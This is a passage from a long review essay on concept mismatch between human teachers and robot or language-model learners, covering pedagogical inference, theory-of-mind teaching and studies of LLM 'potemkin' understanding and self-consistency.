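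Broadening a feature carries the opposite risk, because the robot may apply a correction to more cases than the teacher meant. Suppose the owner later asks for her coffee on an electric cup warmer. The warmer is electronic, so a robot that has generalised from her laptop may keep the cup away from it. The robot also can't easily return to the narrower rule, because "distance to electronic objects" has replaced "distance to laptop". She may care far more about her laptop than about a cheap calculator, but the robot now has only one weight for both. In that case, GENERALIZE has created a new concept mismatch, because the robot can no longer represent a distinction that it could before.

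The wording of a correction often doesn't determine how broadly the robot should apply it. In two of the kitchen scenarios, the robot starts with the same features and hears the same sentence about the stove. In one, the researchers expect it to add a feature for the stove alone and drop the fridge. In the other, they expect it to also extend the new feature to all heat sources. FLEX scored almost perfectly on both, but the score is based on the robot's path, so it can't detect broadening that has no effect in the scene.

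Such a score can also fail to detect that a feature was broadened in the wrong way. In the coffee task, the scene description lists the laptop and the phone as both "metal" and "electronic", and the bowl as neither. A robot that avoided metal would therefore earn the same reward as one that avoided electronics, until it encountered a plastic calculator or a steel tray. The prompt calls for a property that reflects the intent, so the language model is more likely to choose "electronic". But *GIFT* reports that language models can vary unpredictably in how abstractly they describe an intent, and its method does not yet abstain when it is uncertain.

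*RLVF* (2024) describes a similar problem in language models trained on verbal feedback, which can overgeneralize by applying the feedback to prompts where it is irrelevant. Its training method greatly reduced this, with only a small loss on prompts where the feedback did apply. The researchers measured both effects by testing each model on relevant and irrelevant prompts. A similar test for FLEX would include objects, such as the cup warmer, that share the chosen property but that the owner does not want the robot to avoid.

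The robot could also check with the owner before it replaces a feature. It could ask, "Should I keep coffee away from your phone and the cup warmer too?", which would take her a few seconds to answer. This would work best if the robot picked objects covered by the broad version of the rule but not the narrow one.

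## What teacher and learner assume about each other

An owner points at her phone and tells her robot to keep coffee away from it. The robot has to guess what else the rule covers, and her choice of example can help, because she could have pointed at her laptop or a book instead. A pedagogical learner uses this choice as evidence by assuming that its teacher picked the examples to teach it.

### Choosing an example and interpreting the choice

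Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe the two sides with a pair of equations:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

Here h is a rule and d is an example. In the first equation, the teacher favours examples that would make the learner believe the right rule. The number α sets how strongly she favours them. At zero she picks at random, and at very high values she always picks the best one. In the second equation, the learner weights its prior belief in each rule, P(h), by how likely the teacher would have been to choose this example if that rule were right. Each equation depends on the other, so the calculation needs a starting point, usually a literal learner, which only discards the rules that an example contradicts.

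Suppose that a laptop, a phone and a book are on the desk, and that the robot considers three rules equally likely: protect only the laptop, protect electronics, or protect everything. If the owner points at the laptop, a literal learner gives each rule a probability of one third. If she points at the phone, it gives one half to "electronics" and one half to "everything". With α at 1, an owner who means "electronics" therefore points at the phone 60 per cent of the time and at the laptop 40 per cent. (With α at 4, she would choose the phone 84 per cent of the time.) An owner who means "everything" points at the book 55 per cent of the time, the phone 27 per cent and the laptop 18 per cent. A pedagogical learner reasons backwards from these figures:

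| She points at | Learner | Only the laptop | Electronics | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Literal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Laptop | Pedagogical | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Phone | Literal | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Phone | Pedagogical | 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Book | Either | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If teacher and learner keep repeating the calculation, each using the other's latest probabilities, they approach a code in which each object stands for exactly one rule.

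*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* reports three experiments, on rules, prototypes and causal concepts, in which the model fitted people's behaviour well. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) looked at a harder task, in which people taught regular expressions (patterns that match strings of text) by giving strings that did or did not match. Their examples came in clusters, and a learner that treats each example as an independent draw misses those clusters.

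### When the teacher misjudges the learner

Now suppose the robot has no concept of electronics and considers only "the laptop" and "everything". The owner still points at the phone, because that is her best example of "electronics". The phone rules out "only the laptop", so the robot becomes certain that it must keep coffee away from everything on the desk. If she points at the laptop instead, a pedagogical robot becomes 83 per cent sure that only the laptop matters. Her skill at choosing examples doesn't help, because she chooses them for a learner that has the concept of electronics.

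A teacher can also overlook rules that the learner considers. If the phone and the laptop both lie on the left of the desk, the robot might consider the rule "keep coffee away from the left side". The owner wouldn't think of that rule, so she has no reason to choose an example that excludes it.

People make this mistake with each other. In *When teaching breaks down*, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues gave adults a simple teaching task. The adults were confident that they had taught effectively, but they failed to teach naïve learners. Using a formal model of a rational teacher, the researchers concluded that the adults chose high-quality examples but did not rule out some hypotheses that naïve learners found plausible. A second experiment supported this diagnosis. Advice to choose better examples would not have fixed this problem. A person would probably find a robot's hypotheses even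 harder to guess.

### Literal and pedagogical robots

The learner can misjudge the teacher too. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is safer for a robot to assume that people are teaching or that they are just pursuing their goals. In their example, a robot has to work out from a person's route whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who only wants to get somewhere is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a person who wants to teach the robot always takes the grass. If the person takes the pavement, a robot that started with even odds becomes 67 per cent sure that grass is forbidden if it assumes she is pursuing her own goal, and completely sure if it assumes she is teaching. That certainty is justified only if she was teaching.

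Milli and Dragan prove that misreading a literal person as a teacher can never turn out better than the opposite mistake. If U is the payoff that person and robot share, then

U(teaching person, pedagogical robot) ≥ U(teaching person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogical robot)

The first inequality holds because the pedagogical robot is, by definition, the best response to a person who teaches, and the last holds because the literal robot is the best response to a person who doesn't. The middle one requires only that trying to teach a literal robot does no harm.

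They then tested the ranking on routes that 60 people had taken through a grid in an earlier experiment. Each of three tile colours was either safe or deducted two points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants played only for their own points. Others knew that another person would learn from their route and that they would earn a bonus based on that learner's score.

As the proof predicts, the pedagogical robot did significantly worse with people who were only playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogical robot with people who were teaching, when the pedagogical robot should have done better. That difference was not significant, so assuming that people were teaching seems to have brought no benefit even when they were.

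Milli and Dragan's explanation is that some of the people who were supposed to teach behaved literally. The pedagogical model was the better description for only 70 per cent of the people who were supposed to teach, while the literal model was the better description for 90 per cent of those who were only playing. When the researchers simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogical robot's accuracy fell by ten points, to 90 per cent, and the literal robot's hardly changed. This supports the explanation but shows that it is incomplete, because at 90 per cent the pedagogical robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one. People must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

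The researchers gave the pedagogical robot a blend of the two models, which predicted people's moves far better, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They use a small example to show how this can happen. In nine observations, people with goal 1 show behaviour A twice and behaviour B once, and people with goal 2 show B twice and C four times. One model matches these frequencies exactly. Another predicts behaviour less well because it wrongly assumes that people with goal 2 show B twice as often as C. Only B leaves the goal in doubt, since A and C each occur with just one goal. When B occurs, the exact model gives each goal a probability of 50 per cent, while the faulty one gives goal 2 two thirds, and goal 2 was the true goal in two of the three cases. The faulty model therefore gives the true goals a higher joint probability, 0.148 against 0.125. (The published proof has 8/81 instead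 of 0.148, apparently by mistake, since the three doubtful cases give 4/27.) The robot had wrongly assumed that both goals were equally common, and the faulty model's error happened to offset that assumption.

Both robots in this study could represent all eight reward functions. This is typical of research on pedagogy, which, as Sumers and colleagues point out, usually looks at teachers and learners who share perceptions.

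### Finding out that the learner lacks a feature

The teacher in Haug and colleagues' model knows the learner's worldview from the start. A real teacher has to discover it, and the learner can help by showing what it predicts she will do. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, tested this with 87 people who taught a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Whenever the teacher picked up an object, the learner moved to the bin it predicted, and the teacher then put the object in the correct bin.

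Some participants taught a learner that started with no preference among rules, and others taught one that strongly favoured the nearest bin. The rest taught a learner with its shape feature removed, so it could never learn the outer-ring rule. All participants taught first without feedback and then with it.

| Learner | Effect of feedback on the teacher's estimate of what it knew | Effect on what it finally learned |
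|---|---|---|
| No initial preference | More accurate for both rules | None |
| Favoured the nearest bin | No significant change | Better |
| No shape feature | More accurate for the outer-ring rule | Worse |

When the learner lacked shape, feedback led people to give more examples, and more of them from the outer ring. They saw it fail at that rule and kept trying until they concluded that teaching it was impossible. The learner ended up worse than it did when teachers had no feedback. Huang and colleagues don't establish why, but each outer-ring example was meant to teach shape, and the learner could only interpret it as a lesson about something else. Feedback did stop teachers from believing that the learner had understood, which matters if they are about to let it handle their belongings unsupervised.

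A more systematic teacher would notice a missing feature sooner. Huang and colleagues also simulated teachers that consider this possibility from the start, though they think a complete learner is ten times as likely as one that lacks any particular feature. In an invented example, after several lessons a complete learner would still choose the wrong bin 20 per cent of the time, and a learner without shape would do so 70 per cent of the time. Three wrong choices in a row would then shift the teacher's odds from ten to one in favour of the complete learner to about four to one against it. In the simulations, such teachers very quickly identified which kind of learner they had. But the possibilities they considered always included the true kind, and a person who has never wondered whether a robot can see shapes would not be considering a learner that can't.

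The signal also has to be clear. When 17 students taught a real PR2 robot that showed its prediction by turning its head, only nine realised what the movement meant. Others thought the robot was nodding or looking at where the object had come from. The test used only the learner with a preference for the nearest bin, so it doesn't show whether people could detect a missing feature from a robot's gaze.

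### When both see the same things but group them differently

A teacher and a learner may notice the same objects but disagree about which ones are alike. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) studied this with machine teachers and 480 human learners. The teacher had a grid of items in several categories and revealed the label of one item per category. The learner then labelled the rest. The researchers shuffled the teacher's grid by varying amounts, so an item at the centre of its category for the teacher might be at the edge for the learner, next to items from another category.

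Learners generally did better with teachers whose grids resembled their own. A teacher that made no errors but had an alignment score of 0.3 produced about the same results as one that mislabelled 40 per cent of items but had a score of 0.8. The researchers simulated the errors afterwards, by changing the correct answers and rescoring people's responses, so no participant learned from a teacher that made errors. The effect of alignment also varied with the task. When each category filled a column of the grid, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was 0.86 for pictures of dinosaurs but a non-significant 0.59 for blank cells, perhaps because people did not expect categories to form columns.

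In a simulated school, sending every learner to the most accurate teacher gave an average score of 37 per cent. Assigning learners by both alignment and accuracy raised it only to 38 per cent, while the best possible assignment reached 43 per cent. Shuffling moves items without removing anything, so these experiments concern differences in boundaries or similarity and don't test what happens when one party lacks a feature.

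### Teachers that model the learner

Theory of mind is a model of what another agent knows, believes and wants. A teacher's first-order model, which covers the learner's mind, can include what the learner can sense, so it is closely related to the problem of missing features.

*Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2023) describes simulated teachers of this kind. Each learner's goal was to open a door of a particular colour with the matching key, and it could see either a 3 × 3 area, a 5 × 5 area or the whole grid. The teacher watched the learner in a small grid and used Bayes' rule to infer the colour and the field of view. If a learner walks past a blue key three cells away and keeps searching, for example, its goal may be a door of another colour, or it may not have seen the key. The teacher then chose a demonstration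 for a larger grid of nine rooms, with a larger penalty for longer demonstrations.

After watching a learner with limited vision for a full episode, teachers that knew how learners choose their actions taught it about as well as a teacher that knew everything. Teachers that showed every learner the same demonstration did at most half as well. Modelling the learner's mind mattered much less when the learner could see the whole grid, because any demonstration would work.

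A rough model of the learner could be worse than none. Some teachers assumed only that learners head efficiently for their goals. When these teachers saw just ten actions, the value of their demonstrations fell by about 100 per cent for learners with the narrowest view and 75 per cent for those with the next narrowest. They did significantly worse than a teacher that ignored the individual learner and chose the demonstration that was best on average. Like Milli and Dragan's pedagogical robot, they drew strong conclusions from behaviour that their model described poorly.

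Grislain and colleagues also gave the teacher a list of possible goals and fields of view that always included the right ones. A field of view determines how far a learner can see, but the coffee robot could stand directly over a laptop and still not register it. A teacher could infer that kind of blindness from behaviour only if it had already considered the possibility.

### Learners that model the teacher's beliefs about them

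An agent with second-order theory of mind also models what the other agent believes about it. Children seem to do this. In *Do You Know What I Know?*, an adult playing a teacher overestimated, underestimated or correctly judged how well six- to eight-year-olds did at a picture-matching game. The children took the adult's beliefs into account in their choices.

*Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) proposes that a robot model what its teacher thinks it has learned. For example, a person might teach a robot to sort cards into piles by colour. The robot may already have learned that red cards belong in the first pile, while the teacher, unsure of this, keeps playing red cards. A robot that models her doubt can tell her "I know reds belong in Pile 1", or say "I think" or "I'm unsure if" when it is less certain. The paper describes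 planned experiments but has no results.

In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) consider a robot with several teachers. For example, one family member might show it where the mug goes while another is out, and the second might later waste time teaching it the same thing. To prevent this, the robot shows the teacher two arrangements before each turn and indicates which it believes is better. It can choose the pair that best summarises its own belief, or the pair that best corrects what it thinks the teacher believes about it.

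In one illustration, a teacher misses a lesson that rules out three quarters of a robot's candidate rules, so she thinks the robot is considering four times as many rules as it is. A statement aimed at her mistake corrects it completely, but a summary of the robot's average belief leaves her thinking it is considering about two and a half times as many as it is.

In simulations with 20 features, a robot that chose its own questions needed about 32 rounds to learn the goal well. A robot with four teachers who always knew its state needed about 16. When the teachers did not know what the others had taught, it needed about 22. Statements aimed at a teacher's mistakes reduced this to about 19, but summaries did not help.

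The researchers then had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each person took turns with a hidden simulated teacher. The table shows the advantage of the statements aimed at the teacher's mistakes, calculated as the average difference within participants divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

| Compared with | How well the robot's final belief matched the goal | Improvement during the person's own turns |
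|---|---|---|
| No statements | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Summaries of the robot's belief | 0.24 | 0.07 (not significant) |

These effects are small. If the differences followed a normal curve, 0.30 would mean that about 62 per cent of people got a better result with the statements than without them, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The last figure matters most for second-order theory of mind, because a summary requires no model of the teacher. The final result also reflects the simulated teacher's lessons. Modelling people's beliefs had no clear advantage over reporting the robot's own beliefs on the measure that isolates what people taught.

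### When a true statement misleads

Mirenzi and Admoni assume that the teacher and learner share features, and they list this assumption as a limitation of their work. Their robot can be wrong about how much the teacher knows of its progress, but the robot and teacher represent that progress using the same features.

A robot with no feature for laptops may learn from its owner's pushes to stay away from the table edge. If it then shows her two paths and indicates that it prefers the one further from the edge, and the laptop lies near the edge, she will probably conclude that the robot has learned to avoid laptops. The robot has reported its preference truthfully but confirmed her mistake. Second-order reasoning, in which the robot models what she believes about it, would not warn it, because it builds that model from its own features. It can represent her thinking that it cares too little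 about the edge, but not her thinking that it avoids laptops.

Huang and colleagues' sorting task would be a good way to test this. The learner without a shape feature could make statements before each of the teacher's turns, and the researchers could count how many teachers identify the missing feature and how many examples they give first. The choice of statement should make a large difference. If the learner shows an outer-ring object in the nearest bin and that bin happens to have the right shape, the teacher will learn nothing about the gap. If the shapes differ, she can see the gap at once, but the learner cannot tell the two statements apart because it has no shape feature.

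## Whether language models share the teacher's concepts

Unlike the coffee robot, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of text containing the words the robot's owner uses, so it may already interpret them roughly as she does. If so, a designer could put a language model between teacher and learner, and most concept mismatches would disappear.

This argument needs four premises:

1. The model has a concept that matches the teacher's word.
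2. The model applies that concept as well as it defines it.
3. The concept is connected to what the whole system perceives and does.
4. The teacher means the common concept and not one of her own.

The instruction "Keep coffee away from electronics" can go wrong in four ways. The model might not count a hearing aid as electronic. It might define "electronic" correctly but still put the hearing aid on the wrong list. The list might be right, but the robot might misidentify the hearing aid as a pebble in its camera image. Or the owner might mean only the equipment that her employer lent her. If each failure affected 5 per cent of instructions, independently of the others, about 81 per cent of instructions would have none of the four. If each affected 10 per cent, about 66 per cent would have none.

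### Categories in people and in models

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) compares language models with people, using data from three classic psychology experiments from the 1970s. Participants rated how good an example of its category each item was, for 1,049 items in 34 categories. They rated a robin as a typical bird, for instance, and a bat as an atypical one.

The researchers took the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, from more than 40 models. They sorted the words by their embeddings using k-means, which forms a set number of groups so that each item lies near the average of its group. They then measured how well the groups matched people's categories, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for the embeddings at a model's input and about 0.55 for those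 at its best internal layer. Model size had little effect on the score. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as well as or better than models a hundred times larger.

Within categories, people's typicality ratings correlated poorly with the equivalent scores from the embeddings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This matters to a teacher because her rule is least certain at the edge of a category. An owner who says "electronics" is surely thinking of laptops, and may never have considered musical greeting cards. A learner that treats both as equally good examples has no basis for singling out the card to check with her.

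Shani and colleagues also score how efficiently a set of categories summarises the items:

L = I(X; C) + β · D

I(X; C), the complexity, is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. D, the distortion, is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the average for its category, and β sets the balance between complexity and distortion. A lower score means greater efficiency. Suppose a model places a laptop, a phone, a book and a vase at 0, 1, 4 and 5 on a single scale. Grouping the laptop with the phone and the book with the vase gives a distortion of 0.25. An owner who cares about what is expensive to replace would group the laptop with the vase and the phone with the book, which gives a distortion of 4.25. Both groupings have a complexity of one bit, so hers looks far less efficient, although it is the right one for her purpose.

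By this measure, the models' groupings were more efficient than people's categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress meaning aggressively, while people keep distinctions that help them in context. The comparison favours the models, though, because k-means searches for groups with low distortion in the model's own space, and people formed their categories without reference to that space. The typicality result is better evidence that the models' concepts differ from people's.

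Neither result covers closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because the method needs access to the embeddings. A model whose embeddings match weakly might also still rank robins above bats when asked directly.

Correct answers can also come from the wrong concept. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examines the rules that people and AI models gave for ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about working out how one coloured grid turns into another. Of the 2,334 correct rules that people gave, 5 per cent were not the ones the puzzles' designers had intended, compared with 19 per cent of the models' 844 correct rules.

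People were also much more likely than the models to describe the puzzles in terms of objects. The models used such terms even less in their unintended rules, whereas people's unintended rules showed no such drop. In an invented example, "keep the largest shape" and "keep the colour that fills the most cells" give the same answer until a puzzle contains two smaller shapes of one colour that together fill more cells than the largest one does. A model that chooses the second rule may still have the concept of a shape. It has misgeneralized because it did not use that concept, and a teacher who checks only its answers will not find out until a puzzle makes the two rules give different answers.

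### Explaining a rhyme and writing one

People who can define a concept can usually apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask whether the same is true of language models.

They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that returns 1 for every valid use of the concept and 0 for every invalid one. The correct interpretation is f*. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus that all have the same fault. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every misunderstanding that people have, and the researchers call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation still differs from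 f*. (Potemkin villages were façades that gave the illusion of real settlements.)

In the main example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked, correctly answered that it did not.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model gave a correct definition, the researchers checked whether it could also recognise examples, produce its own under certain constraints, and edit a text so that it did or did not fit the concept. The table shows how often models failed these tests.

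| Model | Recognising examples | Producing examples | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Average of all seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The published error rates for recognising examples are double the actual share of wrong answers, because the researchers scaled them so that guessing would score 1. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, complains that this inflates the results. It halves all the figures to compensate, which overcorrects because the researchers doubled only the rates for recognising examples. The scaling is also useful because it shows how much better than guessing a model does. A coin toss gets half of these questions right, so a model that gets 28 per cent wrong has covered less than half the distance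 between guessing and a perfect score.

The post's stronger objection is that the study has no human comparison. Students memorise definitions they cannot apply, and if they do so with these concepts, a definition is not a keystone even for people. The models' failures would still be real, but the study would not show that they are peculiar to machines. Mancoridis and colleagues reply to a related worry, that their tasks might be too hard for people as well, by listing errors that a person who understood the concept would not make. That reply rests on their judgement of the examples, and testing people would have been more convincing.

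They also considered that one definition might be too weak a keystone. In a simulation, they added several recognition questions that a model had to answer correctly, and then counted it as understanding the concept if it got ten more right. Longer keystones helped only modestly. But ten in a row is a demanding standard, since a model that answered each question correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 35 per cent of the time.

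*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that models' errors are alien to people. People and models often failed in similar ways on cause-and-effect problems in which one word had been changed to alter the right answer. In 15 of 22 combinations of problem category and prompt format, Gemma 4 12B's answers correlated with individual participants' answers as closely as the participants' answers correlated with one another. Neither people nor models had to define a concept and then use it, so these problems test the potemkin claim only indirectly.

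A robot that defines "fragile" and then drops the vase has failed its teacher, whether or not a person might do the same. The comparison with people still matters to her in practice, because she relies on her experience of people to judge how strongly a good definition suggests that a learner can use the concept. If models define concepts well but use them poorly more often than people do, she will trust them too early.

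### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misapplies a concept might have a consistent but slightly wrong version of it, or no stable version at all. To distinguish these possibilities, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a new conversation whether the concept applied to what it had produced. GPT-4o's responses conflicted 32 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.5 per cent for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering.

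A second procedure used questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. The researchers also had each model write and grade slightly wrong answers, to catch models that approve of everything. On average, the models' grades differed from the expected ones 31 per cent of the time. In one example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then did not accept its own answer. The reasoning model o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, at 33 per cent compared with 23 per cent. The LessWrong post notes this puzzling result, which nobody has explained.

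These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The closest follow-up is by Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, who tested ten models on 491 concepts with twelve kinds of self-check. They corrected each score for guessing:

adjusted score = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

For a yes-or-no check, an adjusted score of 0.86 means 93 per cent agreement. These are some results for three of the newer models.

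| Check | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a valid example, then accepts it | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Gives an invalid example, then rejects it | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Lists true examples, then accepts them | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Rewrites a question so that "none of the above" is right, then picks that answer | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The models usually accepted a single example of their own but often failed the last check. The individual figures are imprecise because each combination of model and check has about 33 cases on average. A low score also doesn't show whether the model left a correct option in the rewritten question or rewrote the question properly and then failed to solve it.

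The follow-up does not repeat the potemkin benchmark, so its scores do not measure how much newer models have improved. But GPT-4o, which often contradicted itself in 2025, came close to perfect agreement on several of the new checks that ask for examples or properties. Those checks used concepts from general, medical and financial benchmarks instead of poetry and game theory. This suggests caution about the original figures, because how well a model applies a concept may depend heavily on which concepts the researchers choose.

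A designer may also want a model to turn a concept into a complete list, for example of every object that a robot should protect. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tests a similar ability by asking models to list all the acceptable answers to a problem, and compares this with how well they carry out the underlying rule. The models found listing harder. With reasoning switched off, the two newest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, had gaps between the two abilities of 0.041 and 0.140 on numerical problems, on a scale from 0 to 1, and both had a large gap on programming problems. The result depends on the test conditions. Under a different protocol, GPT-5.1's score for writing lists rose from 0.673 to 0.976, with almost no gap left. Omissions can also be hard to spot, since an owner who reads a list of twenty protected objects may not notice that the hearing aid is missing.

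### From the word to the camera

A language model can sort the words "laptop", "vase" and "phone" into the right categories without any connection to a robot's sensors. Suppose a model classifies named objects correctly 99 per cent of the time, but the robot's camera misidentifies closed laptops as folders one time in five. The robot would then protect closed laptops about 79 per cent of the time. A perfect language model would raise this to 80 per cent, while a perfect camera would raise it to 99 per cent.

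We cannot tell from most of the robot studies how large this loss is in practice, because software supplied the objects' positions and properties, as in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*. An exception is Peng and colleagues' test with Spot, a robot that relied on its own camera images.

Researchers could measure the loss by running the same robot on the same desk twice, once with its own camera and once with a hand-written list of everything on the desk. If the robot succeeds only with the list, its language model had the concept and its perception failed. If it fails both times, the fault lies in the concept, the code that measures it, or the planner.

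Systems that handle only text can have a milder form of the same problem, as Hase and Bansal's number task showed. A system that designs posters may write well about legibility without ever seeing the finished poster from across a room.

### What "appealing for a five-year-old" means

A model can share everyone's concepts, apply them well and perceive accurately, yet still misunderstand a particular person. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) describes a client who asks for a poster to be more visually appealing for a five-year-old. The AI system produces bright colours, rounded lettering and cartoons, but the client had imagined less text and bolder shapes. The poster and its audience are clear to both, and neither interpretation of the request is wrong.

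The model's hypothesis space included the poster the client wanted, since it could have produced that poster if she had asked for less text. But there is no single common concept of "appealing" for it to retrieve, because people work out what such words mean afresh for each task. The premise that the teacher means the common concept therefore fails for ordinary words such as "clear", "professional" and "important", even when the teacher's tastes are not unusual.

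Subramonyam and colleagues represent each party's reading as a "frame", which contains the attributes that seem relevant, such as colour and amount of text, and the preferred value of each. It also records how the attributes depend on one another, which combinations are acceptable, what the design should achieve, how much each concern matters and what the design as a whole resembles. Conceptual misalignment is a difference between two frames that matters for the task. If the client's and the system's frames both specify large letters but for different reasons, the two can continue without resolving the difference.

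The framework lists 34 "alignment moves" that could repair a mismatch, in three groups according to what they change:

| What the move changes | How it helps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The situation | Adds information or narrows attention | The client mentions that the poster will hang in a school hallway |
| The reasoning | Suggests another way to work out the meaning | She asks the system to imagine a child seeing the poster from a distance |
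| The frame itself | Changes an attribute, value or priority directly | She ranks readability above novelty |

The best way to revise the poster depends on how much the client knows about the problem. If she only feels that the poster is wrong, the system could show her two versions that differ in one respect. Once she knows that the problem is the amount of text, she can change it directly. If she types "make it less childish" before she knows this, the system may tone down colours that she liked and leave all the text in place.

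*Alignment Games* offers a framework but no new data from users. Two of the researchers developed it over more than 200 hours of discussion, and the paper illustrates it with reported problems in three existing systems. In one, an AI system wrote quiz questions about textbook passages that teachers selected, but it had trouble identifying what to focus on. Under the framework, the system would show what it uses to judge whether something is "important", such as how often a name appears. The teacher could then remove that attribute and give more weight to causes. The researchers acknowledge that different meanings of "important" may not have caused the poor questions, and that only experiments can show whether the steps they propose help.

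The frame on the screen also may not be the one that shapes the output. Subramonyam and colleagues state that it does not reveal the model's internal state. A system could display "text: minimal" and keep producing crowded posters, or respond to that setting by also changing the colours. A concept layer that leaks has the same fault. The test in both cases is to change one entry and check that the poster changes only in that respect.

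The framework works best when both parties can name the attribute in dispute. It helps less with the rule about the grandmother's gifts, because rewording the rule can't identify the gifts for the model. The owner has to list them or label them.

### Teaching a model a new distinction

The owner could invent a word for the things her rule covers. She could tell the model that "nana things" are the vase, the radio and the tablecloth, and then say "Keep coffee away from nana things." A model that can follow the definition can then use the term for a category that has no existing word. The definition combines objects the model already knows, much as Mohan and colleagues' learner built "store" from a pantry and a closed door. It doesn't help with a brooch that turns up the next day, because the model has learned only the three listed members and not how to recognize others.

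An explanation can extend the category only if it connects the word to something the learner can check. "Nana things have a green dot underneath" would work for a robot that can lift objects and see colours. The owner would be adding the distinguishing feature to the objects instead of trying to put it into the model.

Developers can also train a model on reasons, which should make the lesson last beyond one conversation. But the model in De la Fuente and Conmy's experiment could already box its answers, so the experiment concerns when a model uses a behaviour it already knows. It does not show whether reasons can teach a model to distinguish cases it previously treated alike.

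To test whether a stated reason teaches a model which distinction to use, researchers could invent a category that cuts across familiar ones, such as objects that are safe to wet on the outside but not on the inside. One group of models would train on labelled examples, a second on the same examples with the true reason for each label, and a third on the same examples with an irrelevant sentence of equal length. During training, every member of the category would also be made of metal. The test would include plastic members and metal objects that don't belong. If only the second group classified these correctly, those models would have learned from the reason which distinction to use. To find out whether the distinction was new to the models, the researchers would have to try to elicit it before this training, with a careful definition in the prompt.

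### Closed, moved or hidden

One view is that language models now share people's concepts. This view is most plausible for common words, typical examples and text-only tasks. Even the older open models put most everyday objects into roughly the categories that people use, and the potemkin study measured failure rates in models that companies have since replaced several times. Someone who asks a current model whether a laptop is electronic has little reason to worry about a concept mismatch.

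Another view is that the gap now lies in perception and in facts that only the teacher knows, rather than in the model's concepts. The model has the concept "electronics", but a robot may not detect the laptop, and a designer may not know what a client means by "appealing". This view fits the evidence better for physical systems and for words whose meaning depends on the task. It also predicts that improving the language model will help less and less, because a better model would not fix the remaining errors. It does not explain the potemkin results, in which a model had all the relevant text and gave the common definition but still misapplied it.

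Fluent replies hide the gap between a teacher's concepts and a language model's. A model almost always produces a sensible reply, even when it has omitted an instruction or should have asked a question. In the potemkin study, models defined concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time, which would have reassured most teachers, but the same models failed 40 per cent of the time when they had to produce examples.

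Asking the model to check its own work may not expose the problem. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared their consistency scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. After they controlled for medical exam scores, the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes (p = 0.036). Within a single model, consistency did not predict which concepts would cause mistakes (p = 0.66), so the finding rests on differences among ten models and does not establish a cause. Much of the association across models came from one check, in which a model gives a correct answer with an incomplete reason and then judges whether the reason is good enough. A model that leaves out a warning sign when it advises a patient, and does not flag the omission when it reviews the advice, will appear perfectly consistent.

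The last two verdicts are compatible, since the gap can shift to the camera input and also become harder to notice. For robots and for personal or context-dependent goals, the evidence favours both over the claim that the gap has closed. For common concepts in text, the answer depends on how newer models perform, and the most useful study would repeat the potemkin benchmark with current models and a human comparison group.

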